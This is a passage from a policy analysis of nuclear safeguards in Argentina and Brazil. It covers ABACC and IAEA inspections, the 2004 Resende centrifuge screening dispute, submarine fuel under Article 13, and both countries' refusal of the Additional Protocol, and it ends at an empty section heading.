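Euratom also has powers that ABACC lacks. The Commission can penalise companies directly and, in serious cases, withdraw their nuclear material. But Euratom's members do not all have the same duties. France is a nuclear-weapon state, as is Britain, which left Euratom in 2020, and Euratom does not inspect material intended for defence. Argentina and Brazil could copy Euratom's relationship with the IAEA without this inequality.

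### Into Tlatelolco and the NPT

After the signing in Vienna, the two congresses took more than two years to complete ratification. The other commitments followed in this order:

| Step | Argentina | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Quadripartite Agreement in force | 4 March 1994 | 4 March 1994 |
| Treaty of Tlatelolco fully in force | by May 1994 | May 1994 |
| Entry into the NPT | February 1995 | September 1998 |
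| Exchange of letters with the IAEA in force | 18 March 1997 | 20 September 1999 |

Marzo and colleagues count 73 ABACC checks of plant designs in 1994, but only five in 1995 and eight in 1996. The 1994 count was probably high because the new agreement required the agencies to start by examining the existing plants one after another.

In 1992, the members of Tlatelolco, the Latin American treaty that neither Argentina nor Brazil had fully joined since 1967, made it easier for both countries to accept. They amended it so that only the IAEA could carry out special inspections, removing the provision that Argentina and Brazil had expected to cause disputes between neighbours. Cuba was still outside the treaty, so both governments waived the remaining conditions for it to take effect.

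Brazil became a party to the NPT on 18 September 1998 by depositing its instrument of accession. Gonzalez and colleagues date its entry to July, when Congress approved it.

By joining the NPT, Argentina and Brazil also allowed the IAEA to close a gap in the Quadripartite Agreement. Under Article 26, that agreement lasted only as long as the two states belonged to the Bilateral Agreement, which either could leave on six months' notice. A government could therefore have ended IAEA inspections by leaving the Bilateral Agreement. The NPT would have obliged it to negotiate a new safeguards agreement, but the inspectors might have had no right of entry in the meantime.

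In June 1995 the Board authorised the IAEA to settle the matter by letter. Hans Blix, the Director General, wrote to Argentina's ambassador that November and received a reply in January 1997, according to the IAEA's *Accord du 13 décembre 1991 entre la République argentine* (1997). His successor, Mohamed ElBaradei, wrote to Brazil in May 1999 and received a reply in two months, according to the IAEA's *Agreement of 13 December 1991 between the Republic of Argentina* (2000). Both exchanges confirm that the existing agreement satisfies the NPT and Tlatelolco. They also keep it in force for each country as long as that country belongs to at least one of the Bilateral Agreement, Tlatelolco and the NPT, so a government would now have to leave all three to end IAEA inspections lawfully.

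If the Bilateral Agreement ended, ABACC would end too, and nobody has been named, in the letters or elsewhere, to take over the reports and accounts that the Quadripartite Agreement assigns to ABACC. The IAEA would keep its right to inspect but would have to rebuild part of the system it uses to do so.

### A substitute that became a way in

For a few years, ABACC and the Quadripartite Agreement replaced the NPT for Argentina and Brazil. From March 1994 until it joined the treaty, each country had all its nuclear material checked by IAEA inspectors without having accepted the treaty's distinction between nuclear-weapon states and other states. Both then joined anyway, on the same terms as every other country without nuclear weapons. ABACC (2026) describes the result as their full incorporation into the non-proliferation regime. ABACC staff now promote regional systems as a contribution to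 IAEA safeguards, as one did at a conference in Texas in August 2026 (ABACC, 2026).

The earlier agreements made it easier for both countries to join the NPT. The letters show that neither had to accept a new inspector or open another plant to meet its obligations under the treaty. The technical and military objections to inspection were much weaker by then, and the main concession left was one of principle.

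It is harder to show that ABACC caused the two countries to join the NPT. Menem wanted close relations with the United States, and Argentina joined within a year of the Quadripartite Agreement's entry into force. Brazil had the same inspectors and the same agreement but waited three and a half years longer, so domestic politics must explain much of the timing. South Africa, which had built nuclear weapons, joined in July 1991 without first setting up a regional agency. Countries could therefore join without peer inspection, but governments that had spent decades denouncing the treaty may have needed it to show that they had not simply given in.

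Brazil maintained its old complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty even as it joined. When its Congress approved accession in 1998, it attached the understanding that the nuclear powers would take effective measures under Article VI to end the arms race soon and eliminate their weapons completely. The condition could not be enforced, and the five nuclear powers kept their weapons. But it recorded Brazil's view that they had yet to fulfill their side of the treaty, and Brazilian diplomats have repeated this point when other governments have asked them to accept the Additional Protocol, which would give the IAEA wider access.

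## Keeping technology secret from inspectors

Less than six years after joining the NPT, Brazil got into a public dispute with the IAEA over a new enrichment plant at Resende, in the state of Rio de Janeiro. Brazil agreed to let inspectors visit the plant but did not want them to see its centrifuges, whose design it considered a valuable secret. Any enrichment plant can raise this problem. Inspectors have to know where the uranium goes, and the surest way to find out is to look at the equipment it passes through. But that equipment may be what the owner most wants to hide.

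### Following the uranium without seeing the machines

A centrifuge is an upright cylinder that spins uranium hexafluoride gas at very high speed. The heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, drift towards the wall and leave the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers pipe many of them together into a cascade, in which each stage passes richer gas to the next. A machine's performance depends on details such as the material of the spinning part and the bearings that hold it.

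Inspectors can check a good deal without knowing those details. Suppose a plant takes in 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium, of which 0.7 per cent is uranium-235. The operator declares that his product is enriched to 4 per cent and that his waste still contains 0.3 per cent. All the uranium-235 that goes in has to come out in the product or the waste, so the plant should yield

1,000 kg × (0.7 − 0.3) ÷ (4 − 0.3) ≈ 108 kg

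of enriched uranium and 892 kilograms of waste. If inspectors weigh and sample what enters and what leaves, and the figures match within measurement error, nobody has removed a large amount of that uranium.

The calculation covers only the uranium that inspectors measured. An operator who secretly fed in another 1,000 kilograms would gain another 108 kilograms of product, and the declared figures would still balance. The operator could also reconnect the pipes so that the gas passed through the cascades several times and came out enriched enough for a bomb. Inspectors therefore want cameras where gas enters and leaves the cascades, and access to the pipework at times the operator can't predict.

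In the early 1980s several countries with centrifuges worked out a compromise with the IAEA, known as the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. Inspectors may ask without warning to enter the cascade hall, and the operator must let them in within two hours. That is enough time to cover sensitive parts, but probably too little to undo a major change to the pipework.

Instruments can also limit what an inspector learns. ABACC and the IAEA finished testing one such system in 2004 at Aramar, the Brazilian navy's older enrichment site, according to ABACC's *Annual Report 2004* (2004). The system measures neutrons near the cascades and uses software to interpret the readings as "go" or "no-go". An inspector can learn from such a result that something needs explaining without learning much about the machines.

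The Quadripartite Agreement contains general protections for secrets. The IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs. A state must describe the path of the nuclear material and the general layout of important equipment, but the agreement's list of design information does not include the inner workings of a machine.

Article 7(c) lets a state keep documents on especially sensitive designs at home instead of sending them to the IAEA in Vienna. If Brazil invokes it, IAEA staff must read the documents on Brazilian premises or at ABACC's office. Brazil must keep them available so that inspectors can check them again if something in the plant looks different from what they remember. This protects Brazil against a leak from the IAEA's files, but inspectors can't study the documents at leisure or compare them with other evidence at headquarters. They also have to be sure that nobody has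 altered the documents since their last visit.

### The screens at Resende

The state company Indústrias Nucleares do Brasil (INB) ordered the Resende plant from the navy in 2000. Squassoni and Fite's *Brazil as Litmus Test* describes a plan for four modules, the first with four cascades of navy-designed centrifuges. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil Denies IAEA Full Access to Enrichment Sites* reports that IAEA inspectors arrived in early 2004 to find parts of the site and its equipment covered. The association also reported that, during a visit in April, Brazil restricted inspectors to the area around the plant and to monitoring the uranium that entered and left.

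Brazilian officials did not deny that they had covered the equipment. One of them, quoted in the press report *Brazil Shielding Uranium Facility*, said the IAEA could still test the surroundings and the uranium entering and leaving the centrifuges. He was proposing that inspectors rely on the material balance and on samples. The IAEA asked for a better view of the centrifuges to be certain that no uranium was going into a weapons programme.

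Brazil said its centrifuges used two magnetic bearings where others used one, and that this gave it a commercial advantage. Squassoni and Fite report that Brazil also feared two hours would not be enough to cover the sensitive parts before an unannounced inspection. That would explain why it wanted permanent screens instead of temporary covers, although the screens also prevent inspectors from seeing whether anything behind them has changed.

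The two sides narrowed their differences in the autumn. Three inspectors visited on 19 October under limits they had accepted the day before. Odair Dias Gonçalves, the head of Brazil's nuclear energy commission, said the visit would let them judge whether the plant matched the designs Brazil had submitted, according to Dawn's *UN experts inspect Brazilian N-plant* (2004). This time Brazil kept some components behind panels but showed the inspectors the pipes and valves, the parts that could reveal whether someone had rearranged a cascade to make weapons material.

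On 25 November the IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, announced an agreement in principle. He was confident that it would allow "credible inspections" while protecting Brazil's commercial interests, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005). The governments did not publish the full terms. As Squassoni and Fite understood them, Brazil could keep the bearings covered in the first module but had to redesign the centrifuge casings for later modules. The plan also called for extra seals, cameras or similar measures where gas enters and leaves the cascades.

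Redesigning the casings was probably the most useful part of the compromise. If the casing hides the bearings, the operator does not need a screen, and inspectors can look at everything around the machine. But the operator has to plan for inspection before building the machines, and Brazil had already built the first ones.

### ABACC's part in the settlement

ABACC had reached its own agreement on Resende more quickly. Its Secretariat and Brazil agreed on an inspection approach in September 2003. ABACC's Commission then asked specialists in sensitive plants to review it, and they recommended further measures in February 2004. The Commission approved these in April, the month newspapers reported the dispute with the IAEA, and Brazil accepted them as an annex.

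The quick agreement might show that a neighbour's inspectors are easier to admit than the IAEA's. It might also show that ABACC asked for less. Gonçalves, who publicly defended Brazil's restrictions, was one of the four commissioners, and the Commission could hardly have adopted an approach that Brazil strongly opposed. Still, the review was more than a formality, because the specialists asked for more than the Secretariat had requested, and Brazil agreed.

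ABACC also helped look for terms that the IAEA would accept. Brazil presented its proposal to both agencies in Vienna in September. In November, inspectors from both agencies tested a way of checking the design of the first cascade from photographs, without seeing the centrifuges. ABACC reports that both the method and the check were satisfactory. Photographs can show where pipes run and leave out the sensitive parts, but inspectors have to be sure when and where each one was taken.

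In 2004 the inspectors also watched builders pour the concrete bases for the second module's centrifuges. The hall held no secret machines yet, so the inspectors could see how the builders were laying it out.

Article 7(c), photographs and early visits all help inspectors check a plant's design, but inspectors still need samples, cameras and surprise visits to check how the operator uses it later. These procedures take practice, and in December 2025 six ABACC inspectors and six from the IAEA took a joint course on inspecting Brazilian enrichment plants, partly at Resende. According to ABACC (2025), speakers came from the navy's technology centre and INB, the organisations that guard the centrifuge design.

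### What Brazil might have been hiding

Critics doubted that trade secrets were the real reason for the screens. *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* (Milhollin and Palmer, 2004) argued that Brazil was more likely to be hiding the origin of its centrifuges. In 1996 Brazil had arrested Karl-Heinz Schaab, a former employee of a German centrifuge company, whom German prosecutors wanted for selling blueprints to Iraq. Milhollin and Palmer cited evidence that he and other experts had helped Brazil too. An inspector who knew European centrifuges might recognise a copied part. They also argued that the outcome of the dispute over the screens would set a precedent for Iran, which had recently admitted to a secret enrichment programme.

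They also pointed out that a considerable amount of uranium could go unaccounted for at Resende, which would have far more centrifuges than Brazil's pilot plant. Squassoni and Fite mention estimates that Resende could make enough material for six bombs a year if its operators used it for that purpose, a charge that Brazil vigorously denied.

The Brazilian government objected to the comparison with Iran as well as to the specific charges. In April 2004 the foreign ministry pointed out in a note carried by Agência Brasil (2004) that the programme had been under ABACC and IAEA safeguards for ten years and that nobody had questioned Brazil's compliance. Eduardo Campos, the science minister, said in October that Brazil would help the inspectors but protect its technology "as all countries in the world do", according to Agência Brasil's *Brazil is open to inspection of nuclear facilities* (2004).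 Sérgio Duarte, Brazil's disarmament ambassador, called the talks normal for a new plant.

Public evidence does not establish what lay behind the panels. Brazil may have been hiding a better bearing, an embarrassing supplier or both. An illicitly copied centrifuge would not by itself break the Quadripartite Agreement, which concerns what happens to the uranium. But inspectors would have good reason to ask about a secret supplier, because it might also have provided machines for another site. Squassoni and Fite criticised Brazil's secrecy but saw no reason to doubt its basic commitment to remain without nuclear weapons.

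Brazil inaugurated the plant on 6 May 2006 (Morrison, *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present*). The agreement kept Brazil's technology secret and gave the inspectors enough access to satisfy ElBaradei, but the argument in the press had made Brazil look evasive. Brazil might have avoided some of that by agreeing on the screens with the IAEA before inspectors found them.

### A simpler way to sample the gas

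When inspectors can't see inside a cascade, they depend more on samples of the gas in its pipes. They usually attach a metal tube to the line and cool the tube in liquid nitrogen for up to an hour, until up to 10 grams of uranium hexafluoride freezes inside. For plants in Brazil, ABACC sends the tube to a laboratory in Argentina, which needs only a few thousandths of a gram to measure the enrichment. The rest, which is radioactive and chemically reactive, stays at the laboratory.

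ABACC developed an alternative, the ABACC-Cristallini method. The inspectors use a plastic tube of alumina (aluminium oxide) pellets. As *UF6 Sampling Method Using Alumina* (2008) explains, the pellets take up the gas and turn it into a solid compound, uranyl fluoride. The pellets hold at most a few hundred milligrams of uranium, and the inspectors don't need liquid nitrogen. The solid is also easier to transport because, unlike the gas, it does not react violently with moist air.

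The method took a long time to reach regular use. *Validation of the Cristallini Sampling Method for UF6* (Amaraggi, Jacobsson and colleagues, 2017) reports tests at IAEA and European Commission laboratories. The standards organisation ASTM (2019) then published a standard based on the method, and ABACC (2026) dates the method's implementation to 2024.

ASTM lists the confidentiality of a plant's data among the method's aims. The method helps secrecy a little because less material leaves the country for anyone to analyse for other purposes, but the sample must still reveal the gas's enrichment. The larger, practical benefit seems to be that inspectors can sample a pipe quickly and cheaply, and therefore more often, including during unannounced inspections. Frequent samples could reveal unusually high enrichment even when the centrifuges remain hidden.

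### Article 13 and the nuclear submarine

Brazil's planned nuclear-powered submarine, which would carry conventional torpedoes, raises a harder problem because its reactor would use uranium for a military purpose that the treaties allow. The fuel's design is secret because it could reveal how the reactor performs. The submarine's movements are also secret, and inspectors cannot visit it at sea to check the fuel.

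Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement covers uranium used to propel submarines or other vehicles, including prototypes. A state that wants to use uranium this way must inform the IAEA through ABACC. It must declare that the use will not break its earlier promises about imported items, so Brazil has to rely on material and equipment that carry no ban on military use. It must also declare that it will not use the material to make nuclear explosives while the article's special procedures apply.

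The state and the IAEA must then agree on the timing of these procedures and on what the state will report. The state must keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the uranium and of any export. But their arrangement may not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of such activity". The IAEA therefore cannot decide whether Brazil should have a submarine, or demand the submarine's secret designs or patrol routes.

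The special procedures apply only while the uranium is being used to propel or operate the vehicle. Normal safeguards apply again when it returns to another nuclear activity, such as storage or reprocessing of the used fuel. The text does not define exactly when this use begins. If it begins when the uranium leaves the enrichment plant, the IAEA may be unable to track fresh fuel for months or years. If it begins when technicians load the fuel into the reactor, inspectors can follow the uranium until then, but they will have to check it in the factory without learning the fuel's design.

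Article 13 is worded differently from the equivalent rule for most other countries, Article 14 of the IAEA's standard agreement. Under Article 14, a state and the IAEA can suspend normal safeguards on the material. Article 13 provides for special procedures instead, which gives negotiators more room to keep some form of checking.

### The talks since 2021

Brazil told the IAEA in December 2021 that it wanted to begin discussions under Article 13, and it submitted a proposal on 25 May 2022. That autumn IAEA officials visited the relevant sites and then offered their own concept. According to the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024), they designed it to protect sensitive information while still showing that nobody was diverting the fuel. The IAEA, ABACC and Brazil met four more times between May 2023 and November 2024.

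Much of the early work concerned a prototype of the reactor, which the navy is building on land at Iperó. Inspectors can visit the prototype, so it is a useful place to test an arrangement. In February 2024 the IAEA held a workshop for Brazilian designers on planning buildings with inspection in mind. The redesigned casings at Resende were also meant to accommodate inspection. In September the three parties tested a procedure for checking the prototype's design without exposing secrets. The IAEA also suggested technical ways to protect information about the fuel.

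The IAEA also looked for information outside Brazil. After the French president's visit in March 2024, it asked France how it was helping with the submarine. France replied that it had cooperated on the conventional components since 2008. The IAEA could ask because France has its own reporting duties under an Additional Protocol. Other countries that supply Brazil may also have accepted an Additional Protocol, though Brazil has not.

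The talks still had no deadline in March 2026. Admiral Alexandre Rabello de Faria, who runs the navy's nuclear programme, opposed accepting the Additional Protocol as a way to settle them, according to Correio Braziliense's *Brasil não pode abrir mão de submarino nuclear* (2026). He said that Brazil could not make concessions that compromised its defence. As at Resende, Brazil fears that inspections will reveal sensitive details. No arrangement has been publicly announced since then. If the parties reach one, the Director General will send it to the IAEA's Board "for appropriate action", which leaves unclear whether the Board must approve it.

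Rabello expected the submarine to launch in 2037, but *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* (Petrov, 2026) reports a delivery date of 2038 and a navy request for another 194 million dollars a year. Article 13 also covers prototypes, so if Brazil wants special procedures for the fuel, negotiators will need to finish the arrangement by the time the prototype runs, which Rabello hopes will be within five years.

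### Is the article a loophole?

Those who call such provisions a loophole fear that a state could avoid normal inspection by declaring that uranium was for a submarine, then build a bomb with it. The danger depends partly on how enriched the fuel is. In fuel enriched to less than 20 per cent, 75 kilograms of uranium-235 is one significant quantity, but in weapons-grade fuel it is three. Brazilian naval officials have said that modern submarines no longer need weapons-grade fuel. Squassoni and Fite, who report this, nevertheless expected that withdrawing any submarine fuel from safeguards would be difficult to arrange.

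The opposite view is that Article 13 leaves the ban on nuclear weapons fully in force and gives the IAEA figures it can check later. If Brazil declares the fuel for a submarine and cannot present it when the reactor needs refuelling, the IAEA will know something is wrong, though perhaps many years too late. Removing fuel from a sealed, highly radioactive reactor would be difficult and would disable the submarine, so the greater risk is before the fuel is loaded. An arrangement that kept normal inspections in place until loading would close most of the gap, and Article 13 can be read to require one.

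Governments also disagree about who should decide the method of inspection. The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026) reported in September that South Korea had begun talks on its own submarines under Article 14. Cho's *US Backs IAEA Authority To Negotiate South Korean Submarine Safeguards* reports that in November 2026 China said the Board and all member states should settle the method, while the United States said the IAEA already had authority to negotiate. China also objects to AUKUS, the 2021 pact under which the United States and Britain are helping Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines, because it transfers nuclear material for military use. That objection does not apply to Brazil, which intends to make its own fuel, but a rule requiring every member's consent could still delay Brazil's arrangement.

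Australia has welcomed Brazil's work with ABACC and the IAEA. The Australian Embassy in Vienna's statement to the Board, *Agenda item 5(e): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, also defended every member's right to confidential talks with the IAEA's staff, which Australia needs for its own submarines. The five nuclear-weapon states all operate nuclear submarines and do not have to put the fuel under IAEA safeguards, so Brazil can object that even a light arrangement requires more of Brazil than of them. The reply is that those five already have nuclear weapons, so inspecting their submarine fuel would prevent much less. But Brazil spent thirty years refusing to accept that distinction between states.

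## Whether outsiders accept the results

Governments outside South America see almost nothing of ABACC's work because its inspection reports are confidential, but they do praise it. In 2021 the UN General Assembly noted with satisfaction that the Bilateral Agreement had been in force for thirty years. Praise is easy, so a better sign of trust is whether outsiders let ABACC's work replace checks they would otherwise demand. They most often ask for the wider IAEA access that comes with the Additional Protocol, which neither Argentina nor Brazil has accepted. Critics want more than ABACC provides mainly because the two partners might protect each other, the inspectors come from the nuclear industry, and nobody is looking for hidden plants.

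### Could the partners cover for each other?

Outsiders can believe a Brazilian inspector's report on Argentina partly because Brazil would suffer most from an Argentine bomb. That reason is weaker now than it was in 1991, because the two countries have become friends, with ABACC's help. Trade between them grew about sevenfold in the five years after the agreement, and both governments now call their relationship a strategic partnership. A government that exposed a violation by the other would put that trade and partnership at risk. It would also embarrass itself, since its own inspectors had been vouching for the other country for years.

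One government might receive a worrying result and decide not to press the matter, as Argentina did over the Cachimbo shafts. This seems more likely than a joint plot to build a weapon, which would need many people in two countries to keep a secret.

ABACC replies that it is independent of both countries. Its statement to the IAEA's annual conference, *65 Conferencia General IAEA* (2021), says this and also claims solid technical credibility for its work. Marco Marzo, a former ABACC official, made the same claim at a UN meeting in New York. Marzo (2025), in *Future Challenges of Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Safeguards*, reports that more than 350 of ABACC's 3,500 inspections had been unannounced. ABACC is legally separate from the two governments, but they appoint its commissioners and could still agree to ignore violations.

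The IAEA's separate conclusions are a better safeguard against collusion, but how much better depends on how much the IAEA measures for itself. Marzo wants it to measure less and use statistics to audit the findings of the regional inspectorates, Euratom and ABACC, instead of repeating so much of their work. By his figures, countries that already had one of these inspectorates accounted for about 37 per cent of the cost of IAEA safeguards in 2023.

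Suppose the IAEA audits ABACC's reported measurements of 200 drums, and ten of the results are false because the two governments have agreed to hide a loss. If the IAEA only read ABACC's paperwork, it would probably find nothing. If it picks 20 drums at random and measures them again, it has about a 66 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten. With 60 drums the chance is about 97 per cent. The IAEA could therefore skip most of the measurements and still make collusion very risky, provided that its own measurements are reliable and nobody learns in advance which drums it will choose.

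According to Marzo, a group of experts convened by the IAEA's Director General in 1999 proposed ways of using regional findings, but the IAEA's staff did not take them up. He adds that the IAEA has never published the standard a regional system must meet to count as effective. The complaint is fair, because ABACC can hardly earn more trust without knowing that standard. After three decades of joint work, the IAEA still does not accept ABACC's findings in place of its own.

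### Inspectors from the industry they inspect

Sending ABACC's borrowed inspectors across the border keeps them from checking their own employers, but it does less to counter interests the two industries share. A scandal at a Brazilian plant would hurt Argentine exporters too, because foreign customers and regulators tend to judge the two programmes together. Both industries also benefit from light inspections.

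ABACC cites its rule that inspectors on a mission take no instructions from any government, and it cites their qualifications. In 2015 they averaged 20 to 30 years of experience in the nuclear field, and about half held a master's degree or a doctorate. Marzo says a regional system must be independent of government influence, and he thinks ABACC is. The inspectors' qualifications are good evidence that they can recognise a problem, but weaker evidence that they would report one that embarrassed their own profession.

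Joint visits with the IAEA help with this, because an Argentine inspector who wanted to overlook something in a Brazilian factory would often have to do so in front of an IAEA inspector, whose career does not depend on either country's nuclear industry. But the IAEA's presence does not make ABACC's staff or commissioners more independent, and they decide what ABACC does with an awkward finding.

Outsiders can't tell from the number of inspections whether to trust ABACC's results, because an honest inspectorate and a lenient one could both report thousands of visits without a breach. They would learn more from cases in which ABACC's inspectors caught something the IAEA's had missed, or the reverse, but neither agency publishes a record of such cases. A cautious foreign government will therefore rely mainly on the IAEA's conclusion and treat ABACC's as useful support.

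### Sites that nobody has declared

Both inspectorates start from what a government declares. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and the IAEA had been checking its declared material regularly. Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha, a site that inspectors already visited. In *What is important is to keep the commitment alive*, a 2022 interview in CEBRI-Journal, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi recalled that it became clear in the 1990s that the traditional safeguards agreements were not enough.

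ABACC does not search either country for nuclear material that its government has not declared. Its supporters reply that the two countries' nuclear industries know each other well, so somebody might notice the absence of the specialists and equipment that a secret plant would need. They also suggest taking more wipe samples in places where people and vehicles pass. Neither country currently uses separated plutonium or weapons-grade uranium, so even a trace of either would be hard to explain.

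More wipe samples would be useful, but inspectors would still need the right to enter the buildings they wanted to sample. The argument from familiarity is less convincing, since the news of Pilcaniyeu surprised Brazil even after three years of nuclear cooperation. ABACC has since brought the two industries much closer, but nobody has tested whether they would now detect a plant that one government was determined to hide.

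The IAEA's presence does little to fix this weakness without the Additional Protocol. IAEA analysts can study satellite photographs and trade data. The agency can also ask for a special inspection of an undeclared site, but it has very rarely done so. When it asked North Korea for one in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the NPT.

### What the Additional Protocol adds

The IAEA's Board approved a model text for the Protocol in 1997. In addition to reporting its stocks of uranium and plutonium, a country that adopts it must describe its uranium mines, its fuel-cycle research (even where that uses no nuclear material), the workshops that make centrifuge parts, and its exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit such places to check the reports or settle a question, usually with 24 hours' notice. If they are already at a nuclear site, they can ask to see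 another building there within two hours. The country can cover equipment or limit the inspectors' route to protect commercial secrets, as long as the inspectors can still answer their question.

The wider access lets the IAEA give a stronger assurance. Its statement for 2025, as reported in El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news article, divides most countries with comprehensive safeguards agreements as follows:

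| Countries | Number | IAEA's conclusion for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol in force, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Protocol in force, evaluation continuing | 63 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| No Protocol in force | 32 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |

Argentina and Brazil belong in the last row. The IAEA vouches for each country's declared nuclear material but draws no conclusion about whether either has undeclared material.

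This does not mean that the IAEA suspects them. It gave the same limited conclusion to 63 countries that have adopted the Protocol, because it can take years to evaluate a country's whole programme. But those countries can later receive the stronger conclusion, as Morocco did in the statement for 2024, according to Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025). Rasheed reports in *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* that the United Arab Emirates, which began producing nuclear power only in 2020, has now received it four years running. Argentina and Brazil have been under full IAEA inspection since 1994, but they cannot receive the stronger conclusion without adopting the Protocol.

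Most countries have accepted the Protocol. At the end of 2024, 137 countries, or 73 per cent of those without nuclear weapons, had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a Protocol, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. It calls this combination the current "gold standard".

### Why the two countries have refused it

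Both governments point out that the NPT does not require the Protocol. Brazil also has a political objection. Its 2008 national defence strategy ruled out further restrictions under the NPT until the nuclear powers had made progress on disarmament, a complaint its diplomats had made since the 1960s. Its practical objection is that inspectors could ask about the workshops that make its centrifuges and about research for its submarine, which it already guards closely.

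Argentina has less to protect than Brazil. Costa's University of Brasília dissertation on the two countries' nuclear diplomacy between 1995 and 2008 finds that from the 2000s Brazil sought technological autonomy and international status, while Argentina sought foreign markets. Both still rejected the Protocol. Solidarity with Brazil probably explains much of Argentina's refusal, since signing alone would have left Brazil exposed.

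Some of ABACC's supporters make a different argument. They say the Protocol would damage the trust on which ABACC depends, because inspectors would act almost like intelligence agents, searching for what a country has left out of its declarations. They also fear that ABACC would lose influence because the IAEA would carry out new kinds of visit without it. They believe this happened to Euratom after its members adopted the Protocol.

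The objection about disarmament is consistent, but Mexico and South Africa, which also criticise the nuclear powers, have adopted the Protocol. Its provisions for protecting secrets would address some of the worry about centrifuges, though Brazil's experience at Resende suggests that agreeing on the details would be slow. The governments could negotiate a role for ABACC. If ABACC would lose its purpose once somebody looked for undeclared plants, outsiders have reason to worry about what it leaves unchecked.

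At an event in Rio de Janeiro in 2021 for the agreement's thirtieth anniversary, Grossi said that both countries' nuclear programmes had grown and that "such growth asks for a strengthened ABACC and commensurate safeguards verification". According to the IAEA's account, he described Additional Protocols as a move in that direction and offered help whenever the two countries were ready. He also credited ABACC with helping to end a potentially disastrous arms race, which is more than the history supports. In CEBRI-Journal the next year, he said that a "first-generation ABACC" should give way to a stronger binational agency and that transparency should not be a political bargaining chip.

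Grossi is an Argentine diplomat who worked on cooperation with Brazil early in his career, so he is hard to dismiss as a spokesman for the great powers, but he has an institutional interest in wider powers for the IAEA. He also wants all countries to adopt the Protocol, and World Nuclear News' *Grossi aims to strengthen non-proliferation regime* (2022) reports his general appeal to those that had not. His speech in Rio was therefore not evidence of any particular suspicion about Argentina or Brazil. But he still asked for the Protocol in addition to ABACC, rather than accepting ABACC as a substitute.

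### The exception of 2011

The exporting countries in the Nuclear Suppliers Group accepted ABACC in place of the Protocol, at least for the time being. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that only countries with an Additional Protocol should be able to import equipment for civilian nuclear programmes. After years of discussion, the group agreed on stricter conditions for the most sensitive exports, the plants and technology for enrichment and reprocessing, at a meeting in Noordwijk in the Netherlands in June 2011.

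Under paragraph 6 of the revised guidelines, a buyer of such technology must belong to the NPT, comply with it, and meet several other conditions, such as those on security and re-export. It must also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. Suppliers can still approve a sale to a buyer without a Protocol if, "pending this", the buyer is applying appropriate safeguards agreements with the IAEA. These must include "a regional accounting and control arrangement for nuclear materials", and the IAEA's Board must have approved them.

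The guidelines do not name ABACC, but it is one of only two such regional arrangements. Members of the other, Euratom, already had the Protocol, so in practice the exception was for Argentina and Brazil. A country with the same IAEA agreement but no partner to inspect it would not qualify.

Peer verification thus gave the two countries a standing that neither could have had alone. But mutual inspection would not have been enough without the IAEA, and the words "pending this" imply that the Protocol is the eventual goal. The group set no deadline, so Argentina and Brazil can rely on the exception indefinitely.

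The concession is also weaker evidence of trust than it seems. The group decides by consensus and both countries are members, so either could have blocked a rule that shut it out. The other members therefore had to compromise, but because of ABACC they could defend the compromise in public by pointing out that both countries already accepted an extra layer of inspection. Without ABACC, Brazil might still have blocked a stricter rule, but it would have had much less to offer in exchange for an exception.

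The suppliers also gave up little by making the exception and accepting a regional arrangement. Both countries had developed enrichment themselves, so they were unlikely to ask to buy it, and the guidelines set only minimum conditions, so a supplier may still refuse to sell. ABACC does not look for undeclared activity, which is the Protocol's main purpose, so the exception reflects a judgement that the risk in these two countries was low enough to tolerate.

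### Has Argentina moved away from Brazil?

Argentina's nuclear policy has moved closer to that of the United States since President Javier Milei took office in December 2023. CARI, a foreign policy institute in Buenos Aires, says Milei and Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, are sharply divided, both ideologically and personally. Milei has aligned Argentina with the United States and Israel, while Lula has been active in BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China and Russia. CARI also finds that the two governments have stayed pragmatic in particular areas.

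In February 2026 Argentine and American officials met in Washington and, according to the Argentine government, completed the text of a new nuclear cooperation agreement to replace one from 1997. NoticiasNet's *El Gobierno busca renovar su acuerdo nuclear con Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that in August the government hoped to sign it by the end of the year. According to Todo Salta, the agreement would provide the legal framework for later transfers of technology, equipment and nuclear material. Any reactor purchase or contract with a company would have to be agreed separately.

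Argentina's nuclear guidelines for 2026 also rank exports above energy supply, research and regional leadership, and the higher-ranked goal prevails if two conflict. The American company Nano Nuclear Energy plans to invest more than $230 million in producing nuclear fuel in the province of Formosa, according to NEI Magazine. In September the government presented its export strategy at the IAEA's General Conference in Vienna (Caldero, 2026, *Argentina Takes Its Nuclear Export Plan to Vienna*).

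None of this shows that Argentina has changed its position on the Protocol. Neither the published accounts of the negotiations with Washington nor the reports on the new guidelines mention it, although the government says it will preserve the country's non-proliferation credentials. The American law that made full IAEA safeguards a condition of nuclear trade does not require the Protocol. In 2026 Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor was still urging Argentina to conclude one. The four parties to the Quadripartite Agreement have also continued to meet.

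Argentina and Brazil have therefore diverged in foreign policy and commercial strategy, but public evidence does not show that they have diverged over inspection. That evidence is limited, because the text agreed in February is not public and governments seldom announce a change in inspection policy before they have negotiated it. Argentina's motives have shifted somewhat, since a country that wants American investors and foreign customers has more to gain from the IAEA's stronger conclusion than one that mainly wants to protect its own technology. The pressure is not overwhelming, because the Argentine company INVAP has sold research reactors abroad for decades without that conclusion, including one to Australia.

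### If only one partner adopted the Protocol

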